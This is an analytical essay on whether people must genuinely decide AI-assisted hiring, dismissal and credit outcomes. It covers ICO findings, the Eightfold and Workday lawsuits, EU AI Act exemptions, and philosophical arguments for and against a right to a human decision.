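Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study described their tools as decision support. They said hiring managers reviewed scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

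Under the test, some decisions in a single hiring round can count as human and others not, as with the recruiting manager who made real decisions about the green candidates but rejected the red ones at a glance. The ICO contrasts that manager with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides on each one, so all of that recruiter's decisions count as human.

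According to the ICO, employers cannot count specialists' earlier help in configuring the scoring model as human involvement in a decision about a candidate. The specialists finished long before any of the candidates applied, so they could not change the outcome for a particular person.

An employer can lawfully either have a person meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, or accept that some decisions are solely automated and apply the legal safeguards to them. The ICO doesn't require employers to have someone read every application, but an employer can't avoid the safeguards by having someone read only the applications of the candidates it favours.

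The UK approach is stricter than the principal basis test in one respect and possibly looser in another. Kupor asks agencies to classify a whole workflow as a use of AI, while the ICO classifies the treatment of each candidate, so the ICO can find automated decisions inside a process that appears human overall. On the other hand, the ICO's test is whether a person has real influence over the decision and considers whether the automated result is appropriate. The warehouse manager who thinks hard about six lines, and has full power to refuse, might plausibly pass that test. The same manager fails the principal basis test because the six lines are the only justification for the dismissal.

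### The claims against Eightfold and Workday

Two American lawsuits are directed at companies that supply AI outputs to employers. Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring software company Eightfold in January 2026. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, including social media profiles and location data, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone looks at their applications. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

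In their case against Eightfold, Kistler and Bhaumik argue that its scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit reports and background checks. If they are right, Eightfold would have to follow the act's disclosure rules and give applicants a way to dispute errors. The case doesn't depend on showing that the scores are biased.

The act defines a consumer report partly by its purpose. The definition covers certain information about a person that someone uses, *or expects to use*, as "a factor" in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. This is a much lower threshold than "principal basis" or "draws strongly". An applicant wouldn't have to prove that the employer followed the score, or even rejected anyone. The protection applies to the report, so it can begin before anyone takes a final action.

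Eightfold denies the allegations. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyses information applicants provide. A federal judge heard arguments on the motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the time of Epstein Becker Green's review in September. A federal consumer agency issued guidance in 2024 that the act covers algorithmic employment scores, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the act itself.

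In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case that began in February 2023, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools score and rank applicants in ways that disadvantage people by race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports one plaintiff's claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. The plaintiffs sued Workday because they regard it as an agent of the employers that does part of their hiring, and in July 2024 that theory survived a motion to dismiss.

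The case has since grown. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed applicants across the country to join the age claim, and in March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from practices that disproportionately affect older people. In June she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs, develops and operates its tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Epstein Becker Green notes that this could apply even to jobs outside California. Where a vendor runs its screening tool may therefore matter legally, as well as where an employer rejects an applicant.

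These rulings leave open whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Bussing (2026) explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything they allege were true. Judge Lin has allowed much of the case to proceed on that basis, and the parties are now exchanging evidence.

### Tracing back from the final action

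Someone who prefers to judge the final action can answer much of this well by starting with the refusal and tracing back to what in fact justified it. If a bank turns down almost everyone with a low score, the score is the principal basis of those refusals, and the employee who signs them makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to the ICO's red candidates. This method also avoids Genicot's difficulty, because nobody has to guess in advance how a bank will use a score.

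The method doesn't close the gap that worried the EU court, because OQ could establish that her score decided the matter and still not learn how SCHUFA had calculated it. But a legislature can make credit agencies explain their scores without classifying the scores as decisions. Genicot cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a model because it requires agencies to disclose credit scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone will use the scores. The gap is therefore a strong argument for imposing duties on the companies that produce AI outputs, but a weaker one for treating the output as the decision.

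Tracing back also takes evidence, and the vendor holds much of it. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that some of the company's bias tests might be confidential because its lawyers had requested them, but that the underlying data on the tools' performance was not. Judging at the final action would do little for an applicant who could not obtain such data.

#### Applicants nobody looked at

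An employer might invite the top 50 of 1,000 applicants ranked by an AI and never open the other 950 applications. In principle, this is the easiest case to classify. Only the ranking could justify passing over those 950 people, because nobody considered anything else.

In practice, someone first has to notice that a decision was made. The employer has no rejection letter, signature or date for any of the 950 unselected applicants. It may sincerely say that it made 50 decisions, each by a person who read the application carefully. A rule about final actions covers the other applicants only if it treats leaving someone unselected as an action. The ICO does so, at least in effect, since its findings on low scorers include cases in which managers didn't intervene at all.

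Kupor's memo is less clear on this point. M-25-21 presumes that ranking candidates is high-impact, and to rebut the presumption an official must review the results and the documents behind them. The memo also calls for particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant from consideration, but an applicant ranked 700th may never be formally removed. An agency also completes only one determination for the whole use, marking it "high-impact" or "not high-impact" on the form. An agency that properly reviewed 50 applications and ignored 950 should tick "high-impact", but it could cite the 50 reviews in support of ticking "not high-impact".

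A better rule would make the employer apply the test to the applicants it passed over, since they are the ones with something to lose. The employer could start with the lowest-ranked applicant and ask what, apart from the rank, justified the result.

#### Claims of independent review

Reading all 1,000 applications takes about twenty times as long as reading 50. If an employer can avoid further duties by claiming to have reviewed every application independently, it has an obvious reason to make that claim.

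The appendix to Kupor's memo has a model determination in which an agency describes its "independent review, evaluation, and adoption steps" and concludes that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency official writes the determination, and the agency's own chief AI officer receives it. To prevent abuse, Kupor requires the documented facts to support the conclusion. An assertion that someone reviewed the output isn't enough, and the agency must reconsider if an audit shows that its review isn't working as described. His office also plans to cover AI-assisted processes in its oversight of agencies' hiring. But the memo gives applicants no right to challenge a description they think is false.

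A description can also be false without being dishonest, as the ICO's employers showed. A head of recruitment knows what the procedure requires managers to do, but may not know what they do when they still have 300 applications left at five o'clock.

The paperwork can also mislead. Kupor sensibly wants summaries to refer back to the source documents, so that an official can check them quickly. But an official who has read only the summary can copy its citations into the written reasons, which will then look much like those of someone who read the file. For scores, the memo even allows an official to review "in summary form" how the system derived them.

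Treating the AI output as the decision wouldn't remove the temptation to understate its influence if the rule still depended on how much people relied on it. After SCHUFA, a bank that wants to keep scores outside Article 22 has a reason to say that it merely considers them alongside other factors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's threshold is harder to avoid, because a score that the bank considers alongside other factors is still "a factor". However, such a rule also covers many reports that made no difference to anyone. That breadth seems justified for a duty to disclose a score and correct its errors, but it would be harder to justify if every such report required a full human review.

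### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies systems before anyone uses them on a particular person. It lists recruitment, dismissal and credit scoring as high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform preparatory tasks. The vendor assesses for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption.

The vendor of the warehouse's summarising tool could say that the tool only condenses documents and that the manager does the evaluating. The truth of that claim depends on whether managers open the file, which the vendor can't know when it puts the tool on the market.

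One employer may use a summary only to prepare for a decision, while another may base the whole decision on it, much as Genicot found with credit scores. Ordinary summaries can lose caveats, which is a reason to be sceptical of a vendor that assumes its summaries don't influence the decision.

The EU amended the act in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed that vendors claiming the exemption no longer have to register their systems, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that this proposal failed. Vendors must still enter these systems in an EU database, though with less information than before. They must also document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. Vendors therefore face more outside scrutiny than a US agency does when it notifies its own chief AI officer, although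 the document describes what the vendor expects customers to do, not what they actually do.

The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Until then, people in the EU who are denied a job or loan because of a score will mostly have to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

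## The case for requiring a human decision whatever the model's accuracy

Kupor's test and the ICO's both help to establish whether a person really made a decision, but not why a person should have to make it if a model would make fewer mistakes. If the only reason were that current models are unreliable, the requirement should lapse as they improve. Some philosophers and legal scholars therefore defend human decisions on grounds that depend less on the model's error rate, or not at all. They appeal to respect, answerability, participation, the treatment of exceptions, and shared vulnerability. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers the possible justifications and finds each inadequate.

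### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms that such a right could take:

- Contest: the decision subject can ask a human reviewer to reconsider a decision that an AI system has made.
- Opt-out: the decision subject can choose a human decision-maker instead of the system.
- Exclusion: machines take no part at all in certain kinds of decision.

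A manager's sign-off on a dismissal differs somewhat from each of these. It comes before the final action, whereas a contest comes after the decision. Unlike an opt-out, it doesn't depend on anyone asking for it, and unlike exclusion, it lets the AI system advise. The paper also warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear. The warehouse manager who reads only the six-line summary is close to that line.

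Supporters of the right to a human decision disagree about which form of it matters most. In a Schmidt Sciences *Community Perspective* interview, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas says he primarily means a right to have a person make the decision in the first place, not a right to appeal against an AI decision. He links this to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's view that computers should never be allowed to make certain decisions, and admits that the hard part is working out which ones.

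Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, proposes a more flexible version of the right than Tasioulas does. Shany, a human rights scholar, would start from people's choice to opt out of an AI decision or challenge it before a person. Either effective human oversight or an accessible appeal could satisfy the right, provided that someone can meaningfully reconsider the result. A good appeal after the dismissal might therefore be enough for the warehouse worker, whereas Tasioulas's version entitles the worker to a human decision before losing the job.

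### What it would mean for a model never to err

Even if a credit model perfectly predicted who would repay, the lender would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank's system designed to keep out risky borrowers even if it also turns away some safe ones. Someone at the bank chose that priority, and better predictions could not have shown that the choice was right. In the warehouse case, a perfect forecast of the worker's output would not determine whether someone just back from medical leave should get more time.

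An argument for requiring a human decision is independent of accuracy if it would still hold with a model that always reached the decision a careful, well-informed person ought to reach.

Some decisions may have no single right answer. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that when values conflict, several options may be acceptable and none of them best. A white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), which Tasioulas directs, applies this to hiring, where two employers can reasonably give different weight to a candidate's enthusiasm, expertise, loyalty and honesty. Tasioulas sees this as a reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters by making them. But that benefits the person choosing, and an applicant might prefer consistency. Tasioulas accepts that this benefit has to be balanced against consistency.

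He also thinks the case for human authority can hold even where a single correct answer exists. He contrasts a cancer patient, who may care only that the diagnosis is accurate, with a criminal defendant, who seems to lose something when sentenced by a machine, even one less biased than a judge. Decisions about work and credit fall between the two. Estimating whether someone will repay a loan is much like making a diagnosis, while dismissing someone for poor performance is more like sentencing, because it judges what they have done.

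### Respect

Susienka's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Every person is entitled to *recognition respect*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to someone simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision is grave, showing this respect requires someone to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the judgment for this particular individual, understand what it will mean for their life, and take responsibility for it.
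3. An AI system can't do this, and a person who merely reports its output doesn't do it either.
4. So leaving a grave decision to an AI system denies the individual recognition respect.

Susienka says that this holds even if human experts agree that the AI's decision was correct. It would also still hold if AI improved in some ways. Susienka doubts that AI agents will become capable of self-reflection or recognition, but adds that even a system that could bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

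Many readers will hesitate at the second step. If a dismissal is justified, it isn't obvious that the worker gains anything from the manager having found the decision difficult. Perhaps the worker only needs to hear the news decently, and a considerate manager could deliver a decision the machine had made. Susienka answers that the manager would then be passing on a result without taking a position on it, and that the worker deserves to deal with someone who does take one. This is hard to prove to someone who doesn't feel it, but people commonly react to bad news from an institution by asking who decided, which fits Susienka's view.

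Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, whereas "I deserve a judgment about my case". This objection is weaker, because a loan officer who has seen a dozen restaurants fail will judge the next one partly by them, and few people would call that disrespectful. A better argument is that someone has to decide whether the generalisation should count against this applicant.

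In the same paper, Susienka also considers how handing over decisions affects the people who used to make them, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. People who stop making hard decisions may lose the ability to make them, and may also stop questioning the rules they apply. A manager who has to dismiss three people for missing an output target may begin to wonder whether the target is reasonable. If software applied the target automatically, perhaps nobody would. That would be a loss even if the model applied the existing rules perfectly. But the argument doesn't show that each worker is entitled to a human decision, because managers could maintain their judgment by deciding only some of the cases.

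### Answerability

Tasioulas raises answerability in both the interview and the essay, though briefly. Put together, his remarks suggest this argument:

1. Someone who suffers a serious decision is entitled to reasons that justify it, in terms they can understand, and to somebody who will answer for it.
2. An account of how a model produced its output is not necessarily a justification, and the model can't answer for the decision as a person can.
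3. So a person who can give reasons and answer for them should make the decision.

An abstract on OxTalks for an Oxford talk describes a similar justification, that people want to be judged by an agent that can understand and explain moral reasons. The speaker concludes that the right to a human decision can be justified, but that doing so is surprisingly complicated.

If the model never erred, nobody would need to take the blame for a mistake, so that part of the argument would no longer apply. But people could still reasonably ask for the reasons behind a correct decision. The warehouse worker might accept that the output figures are right and still want to know why the company didn't offer lighter duties.

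The main difficulty is that language models can now write fluent justifications, and human reasons aren't fully transparent either. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, discuss an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from AI than from humans. Judges' published reasons don't reveal the effects of mood or upbringing, yet litigants still argue with them. If a model's written reasons for refusing a loan are sound, a borrower could argue with those too.

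A manager can adopt the reasons for a decision and be held to them, which a model can't. If a worker whose output fell points out that the fall followed medical leave, the manager can admit to having missed this or explain why it made no difference, and must then stand by that answer. A company could also promise to stand behind whatever its software writes, and that promise may be worth more in law than a manager's word. The argument therefore shows that someone must answer for the decision, but it is less certain that this must be an individual rather than the employer.

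### Participation

Metikoš and van Domselaar review theories of fair procedure in order to work out what explanations people should get when courts use AI. Two of those theories value a person's participation in itself, whether or not it improves the result. On one, which they illustrate with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a person in a legal case is not an object for others to make a decision about, but someone whom the court should inform and consult. On the other, people's sense of their own worth depends partly on how institutions treat them, so being heard matters to their standing as equals. Applied to decisions made with AI, the argument is roughly this:

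1. People have a claim to take part in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Taking part means addressing someone who listens and could change their mind as a result.
3. An AI system doesn't listen in this sense, even if it processes what the person has written.
4. So a person must hear the decision subject and be free to decide differently.

The second step is stronger than some of the theory behind it. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote a definition of "voice" by Meyerson and Mackenzie, under which authorities must be willing to listen attentively "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome". That may be adequate for a trial in which the law leaves the judge no choice. In a dismissal, it would allow a manager to hold a polite meeting after the decision was already final, and the worker could fairly call that a sham.

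A model that never erred would be a problem for the stronger version. A manager who departed from the model's decision because of something the worker said would be making a mistake, but if the manager could never depart from it, the meeting would again be a sham. Tasioulas's point about acceptable options offers a partial solution. If a dismissal and a final warning are both defensible, a manager whom the worker persuades to choose the warning has made no error. Where there is only one right answer, the worker has only the weaker kind of voice.

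The weaker kind still has some value. Research by Lind and Tyler, which Metikoš and van Domselaar cite in their review, indicates that people care about being treated fairly whatever the result, perhaps because fair treatment signals that they are valued members of a group. But Metikoš and van Domselaar also warn that authorities can use the appearance of a fair process to make people accept bad decisions.

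The third step also needs further support. A system can change its recommendation in response to a worker's statement about medical leave, so it can be "moved" in a causal sense. Anyone who thinks this isn't enough must explain what a human listener adds. The most likely answer is recognition, which returns to Susienka's argument. The case for requiring a human decision is simpler with real, fallible models, because the worker may know something that isn't in the file.

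### Exceptions

Cen and Raghavan, two computer scientists, make an argument that is closer to ordinary worries about error. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, reason as follows:

1. Every rule learned from data is unsuitable for some people, through no fault of their own.
2. Nobody can reliably pick those people out in advance. Anyone who could would simply correct the rule.
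3. High accuracy is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule suits a given individual.
4. So a decision-maker should apply the rule to someone only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that they are an exception. The greater the possible harm, the more care is due.

Cen and Raghavan assess a rule on three factors: how individualised it is, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm could follow. If the possible harm is small, a cursory look is enough. If it is large, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the rule, and inflict the harm only when sufficiently confident that they are not. The person doesn't have to prove that the rule was wrong in their case.

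They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences. Because death is so serious and irrevocable a punishment, the court required sentencers to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence, even if a death sentence might be appropriate for most people convicted of the crime.

A person can be an exception because the data contain too few similar people, because the model is too simple to capture what sets them apart, or because it learned from a population unlike the one it now assesses. The warehouse case illustrates a fourth cause, which Cen and Raghavan call partial observability. Suppose two workers have the same falling output and the same warnings, but one of them was ill. A system that receives only the output and the warnings can't distinguish them, so it will treat the worker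 who was ill like the other one.

This argument applies even to very accurate models. A model that is right for 99% of 10,000 people is wrong for 100 of them, and its accuracy for the others does not help those 100. The argument would not apply to a model that never errs, since there would be no exceptions to look for.

Deployers also find it hard to know whether a model has reached such accuracy. A lender finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. An employer likewise never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Wrongful refusals, which matter most to decision subjects, are therefore the hardest mistakes for deployers to count, so claims of near-perfect accuracy deserve the most doubt when they concern refusals.

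This argument is a reason to check decisions carefully, but a person need not do the checking. A second model could search the personnel file for facts that might explain the fall in output, and a lender could ask for another bank statement whenever its score is uncertain. If such checks found more exceptions than a manager would, the argument would be a reason to use them instead.

### Shared vulnerability

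The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect error-based arguments for human judgment to weaken as machines improve. Their 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* looks for a firmer basis:

1. In a democracy of equals, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. This makes the judge see that the roles could have been the other way round.
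3. A machine can't go to prison, lose its job or be refused a home loan, so its role and the decision subject's can never be reversed.
4. So a person should make the judgment.

Their central example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. Tasioulas makes a similar point when he says that a human judgment can show "reciprocity and solidarity", and Susienka describes shared vulnerability as a source of compassion. The argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that never erred would not weaken it.

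The argument that people should be judged by someone who could be in their place fits a company less well than a jury. Employees don't take turns at deciding as equals. A warehouse worker will never judge the manager, although the manager also has a boss and could be dismissed too. A loan officer probably has a mortgage, but may be in little danger of being refused one. Being vulnerable doesn't always make people kinder, either. A manager who fears for their own job may sign off on a decision more readily, because refusing would mean explaining a missed target to someone senior.

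### Sign-off, opt-out, review or explanation

All five arguments can support sign-off, but they differ on how far a weaker protection would do instead.

| Argument | Sign-off before the action | Opt-out | Later review | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Yes, if the signatory endorses the decision | Only for those who ask | Too late for the original decision | No |
| Answerability | Yes, if the signatory can give reasons | Only for those who ask | In part, as the reviewer can answer for the result | Only if someone stands behind it |
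| Participation | Yes, if the signatory hears the person first | Only for those who ask | In part, if the action is reversible | No, but it helps people take part |
| Exceptions | Yes, but the check need not be human | Weakly, as people may not know they are exceptions | In part, if the action is reversible | No, but it can reveal an omission |
| Shared vulnerability | Yes | Only for those who ask | In part, as a person judges in the end | No |

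With an opt-out, nobody has to accept a human decision they don't want. Susienka concedes that someone who has suffered repeated bias from officials might prefer an AI judge, and does not think the law should necessarily prevent that choice. If the right exists for the sake of the person affected by the decision, that person should normally be able to give it up.

But opting out is hard in employment. Applicants first have to know that an employer uses AI, which a vague privacy notice may not make clear. They may also fear that asking for a human decision will make them seem difficult. A worker might have to opt out before knowing that their employer was considering dismissing them. Shany gives consent only limited weight where serious harm is possible, partly because companies can use AI to manipulate it. Shany also considers Article 22's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and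 consent too generous.

Later review is most useful to people who can wait. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a credit card, it can issue one a week later with little lost. The dismissed warehouse worker may have missed a month's rent by the time an appeal succeeds, and the manager who hears the appeal may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Later review also leaves a problem of respect, because the company has already ended someone's employment without anybody deciding that it should.

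An explanation is the least demanding protection, but it can make the others effective. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Shany quotes, entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes using a high-risk system's output. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the warehouse worker learned that the main elements were the fall in output and the warnings, they would see that nobody had considered the medical leave. Metikoš and van Domselaar find that most theories of fair procedure favour this kind of specific explanation over a general account of how the system works.

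The arguments therefore support requiring human sign-off for actions that are serious and hard to undo. For lesser or reversible actions, an opt-out or a review soon afterwards may largely meet the same concerns.

### Employers and lenders

Much of this literature concerns the state. Metikoš and van Domselaar write about courts, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mainly about juries, and Susienka about judges, doctors and citizens. Their arguments may not apply to a bank, which has no general duty to lend to anyone.

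Susienka chose judges and doctors as examples deliberately, because they already have duties to particular people. The warehouse manager is in a similar position, having directed this worker daily, perhaps for years, and employers have duties of care towards their staff. Job applicants and new loan applicants are usually strangers to the employer or bank, while an existing borrower who has fallen behind is somewhere in between. On this reading, the argument gives good support for requiring a human decision in dismissals but little support for requiring one in first-round rejections.

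But Susienka implies that a moral agent is needed to some extent even without an existing relationship, by writing that the need is "even more true" where one exists. Another of the paper's examples is someone who is denied coverage for a life-saving treatment, and the insurer may well be private. However, Susienka lists liberty, health and relationships as the areas most likely to need protection. Work and credit aren't on the list, and Susienka leaves the final boundaries to public debate.

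Tasioulas asks whether ranking résumés automatically is disrespectful to job applicants in general, apart from any bias, but doesn't answer in that essay. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) is more definite. It lists credit approval and employment among the areas where people should keep the "final say or review". The "or" leaves open whether a person must decide before an applicant is refused or need only review the refusal afterwards.

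Shany's proposed right explicitly covers decisions on job applications, promotion and credit. It would also apply to recommendations that people routinely follow, so a lender couldn't avoid it by describing its score as advice. But international human rights law mainly binds states, which is an obstacle to applying the right to companies. Companies have a recognised responsibility to respect human rights, but it began as a social expectation, and attempts to make it a legal duty came later.

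Some states have closed that gap by legislating. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to banks and employers, and China's data protection law lets people reject significant decisions made only by automated means. These laws show that a duty on private companies is workable, but not that respect or reciprocity requires one.

Many American employers may lawfully dismiss someone without giving any reason, so a sceptic could argue that it seems odd to insist that the worker is entitled to a *human* reason. One can reply that the law is too permissive, but that is a larger argument about employment and has little to do with AI.

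A better reply concerns scale. When each employer reads applications in its own way, someone underrated by one may do well with the next. Cen and Raghavan warn that a popular hiring algorithm could overlook the same person repeatedly, and the Stanford study of a shared screening algorithm suggests that this can happen. A vendor whose scores decide who gets interviews across an industry has more power over people's lives than any single recruiter had, so it is more reasonable to hold it to public standards. Human sign-off is only one remedy, however, and employers could also use a wider range of tools.

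The time that human review takes also limits the duty. None of the arguments clearly requires an employer to read all 10,000 applications in the ICO's example. Susienka's argument concerns grave decisions, and losing one application among many is rarely grave. Cen and Raghavan would require more care where the harm is greater. Shany would allow limits on the right if they are lawful, serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. He mentions parking tickets as something people may reasonably expect a machine to handle. Dismissals are far fewer than applications and do more damage. Reading a 40-page file before dismissing someone might take an hour or two, which is a modest amount of work.

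### Why a nominal sign-off isn't enough

Suppose the manager sees the AI's recommendation to dismiss an employee and clicks "approve" without considering whether it is right. The company can now name the person who authorised the dismissal, but this satisfies none of the five arguments for requiring a human decision.

The manager hasn't endorsed the judgment or thought about what it means for the worker, so the manager shows the worker no recognition respect. Nobody has heard the worker's side or checked whether this case is an exception. If the worker asks for reasons, the manager can only repeat the system's. The argument from shared vulnerability doesn't apply either, even though the manager could also lose a job, because it depends on the judge seeing that the roles could have been reversed, and a manager who isn't judging has no occasion to see that.

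Requiring a signature from someone who had little real control over a decision can do harm by putting the blame on them. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", who serve mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. Susienka also doubts that people who can override an AI system would often do so.

A manager who thinks hard about the six-line summary but never opens the file is a more difficult case. This manager may take the decision seriously, accept responsibility for it and be willing to defend it, which goes some way towards respect and answerability. But the manager is picturing an employee whose work got worse for no apparent reason, when the real employee had a reason that the summary left out. If respect means attending to someone's particular circumstances, a manager who doesn't know them can't show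 it, however sincere. A worthwhile sign-off therefore requires access to the source record and enough time to use it, and in a dismissal it also requires hearing from the worker.

### Favourable decisions

People rarely complain about getting a loan, so a lender might let its software approve applications and send only the proposed refusals to a person. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule. The system may build a queue for people to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own".

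The exceptions argument supports the difference in treatment, because the care owed depends on the possible harm. Susienka's argument does too, since approving a car loan carries little moral weight. Article 86 of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, giving a right to an explanation only to people who consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Some approvals are less favourable than they look. A lender may approve a smaller sum than the applicant asked for, or charge a higher rate, and either can amount to a partial refusal. A loan the borrower can't afford may do more damage than a refusal. An exemption for approvals should therefore cover only those that give applicants what they asked for on ordinary terms, after a check that they can afford the loan.

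Scarcity causes a bigger problem. An employer with 50 interview places can't invite one applicant without leaving out another, so automatic invitations are also automatic rejections. A bank that can lend to everyone who qualifies doesn't have this problem, but *AllotNet*'s queue could create it if the aid ran out before the reviewers reached the end. For jobs and anything else in limited supply, people the system never formally rejected also need the protection of a human decision.

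## The case for letting the more accurate decider decide

Suppose a lender refuses a car loan to someone who needs the car to get to work and would have repaid the loan. The applicant can't get to work, whether a loan officer thought about the case for an hour or a model rejected it in a second. People who would give the decision to the more accurate decider therefore argue that requiring a human to sign off protects applicants and employees only if it leads to fewer wrongful refusals and dismissals.

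Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a right to a human decision. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

### Four justifications that Huq rejects

Huq looks for a justification in four places: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the decision-maker's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He writes about decisions by the state, but he counts hiring among the tasks machines could plausibly take on, and much of his reasoning also applies to employers and lenders.

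Huq notes that American due process law requires a procedure with an acceptable risk of error over many cases, not a correct decision in each one. The comparison is therefore between whole systems, and he thinks the evidence generally favours machines on tasks that both humans and machines can do. He takes seriously the worry that a machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but answers that human errors can be just as unevenly spread, and there may be more of them.

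The second group of arguments concerns the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or to offer reasons. Huq doubts that taking part has much value if it can't change the result, or that officials always treat people with more dignity than machines do. An overworked official may judge someone in a few minutes, or simply dislike them, and some people would rather not have a stranger examine their failings. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human treatment is respectful, but a weaker one to Susienka, who asks for a person who takes the decision seriously. Huq admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to one version of the participation argument, which holds that the state's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens' personal involvement in its legal processes. That version matters less here because a bank makes no such claim on its customers.

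The wish to offer reasons is harder to dismiss. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq responds that one case can't settle the matter, because people whom the system had correctly refused could appeal too. Those with more money or education would probably appeal more often, and the reviewer would have no easy way to tell a true story from a false one. He suggests that human review could amount to "undue process" where it raises the overall error rate.

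Huq supports this with the history of federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. As Huq concedes, a disparity does not in itself prove a mistake, so this is weaker evidence than a count of errors would be.

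If a system lacks an important fact, Huq would rather add it to the data for everyone than correct the result for whoever complains. In the warehouse case, the employer would include medical leave in every performance assessment, which would protect the next worker as well as this one. But somebody first has to discover that the fact is missing, and Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases might help.

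The third group of arguments rests on the principle that decisions should be based on reasons and on evidence about the individual. Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons, and that a system's designers put reasons into it when they choose its goal and data. He accepts that statistics about similar people can be a sound basis for predicting something, such as whether someone will repay a loan. But he thinks they are a poor basis for holding someone responsible for a past act, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what the person did won't deter anyone. This distinction matters for employment, since a dismissal for theft depends on whether this employee stole, whereas most loan decisions are predictions. Huq still doesn't think it justifies a general right to a human decision, because a machine can be given individual evidence and a person may rely on statistics.

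Finally, human decisions might slow the use of state power, or allow legal rules to develop over time. Huq sees some value in this but thinks an individual right is the wrong way to achieve it, because people who each invoke a right in their own case are unlikely to change the balance of power between themselves and a large organisation.

### A right to a better decision

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than to a human one. In statistics, a credit model is well calibrated if about 20% of the borrowers it puts at a 20% risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves much of the detail for later work.

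In a shorter essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq prefers to enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits, because the people who sue are not a fair sample of the people wronged. The review would examine how many errors the system makes and who is harmed by them, and the designer would have to justify the design against the best technology available.

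Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis in The Regulatory Review and describes the aim as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He adds that people don't always want a human. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers with a fully automated tool, and customers who have used it are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. However, the stakes in these disputes are much lower than in a decision to dismiss someone from a job.

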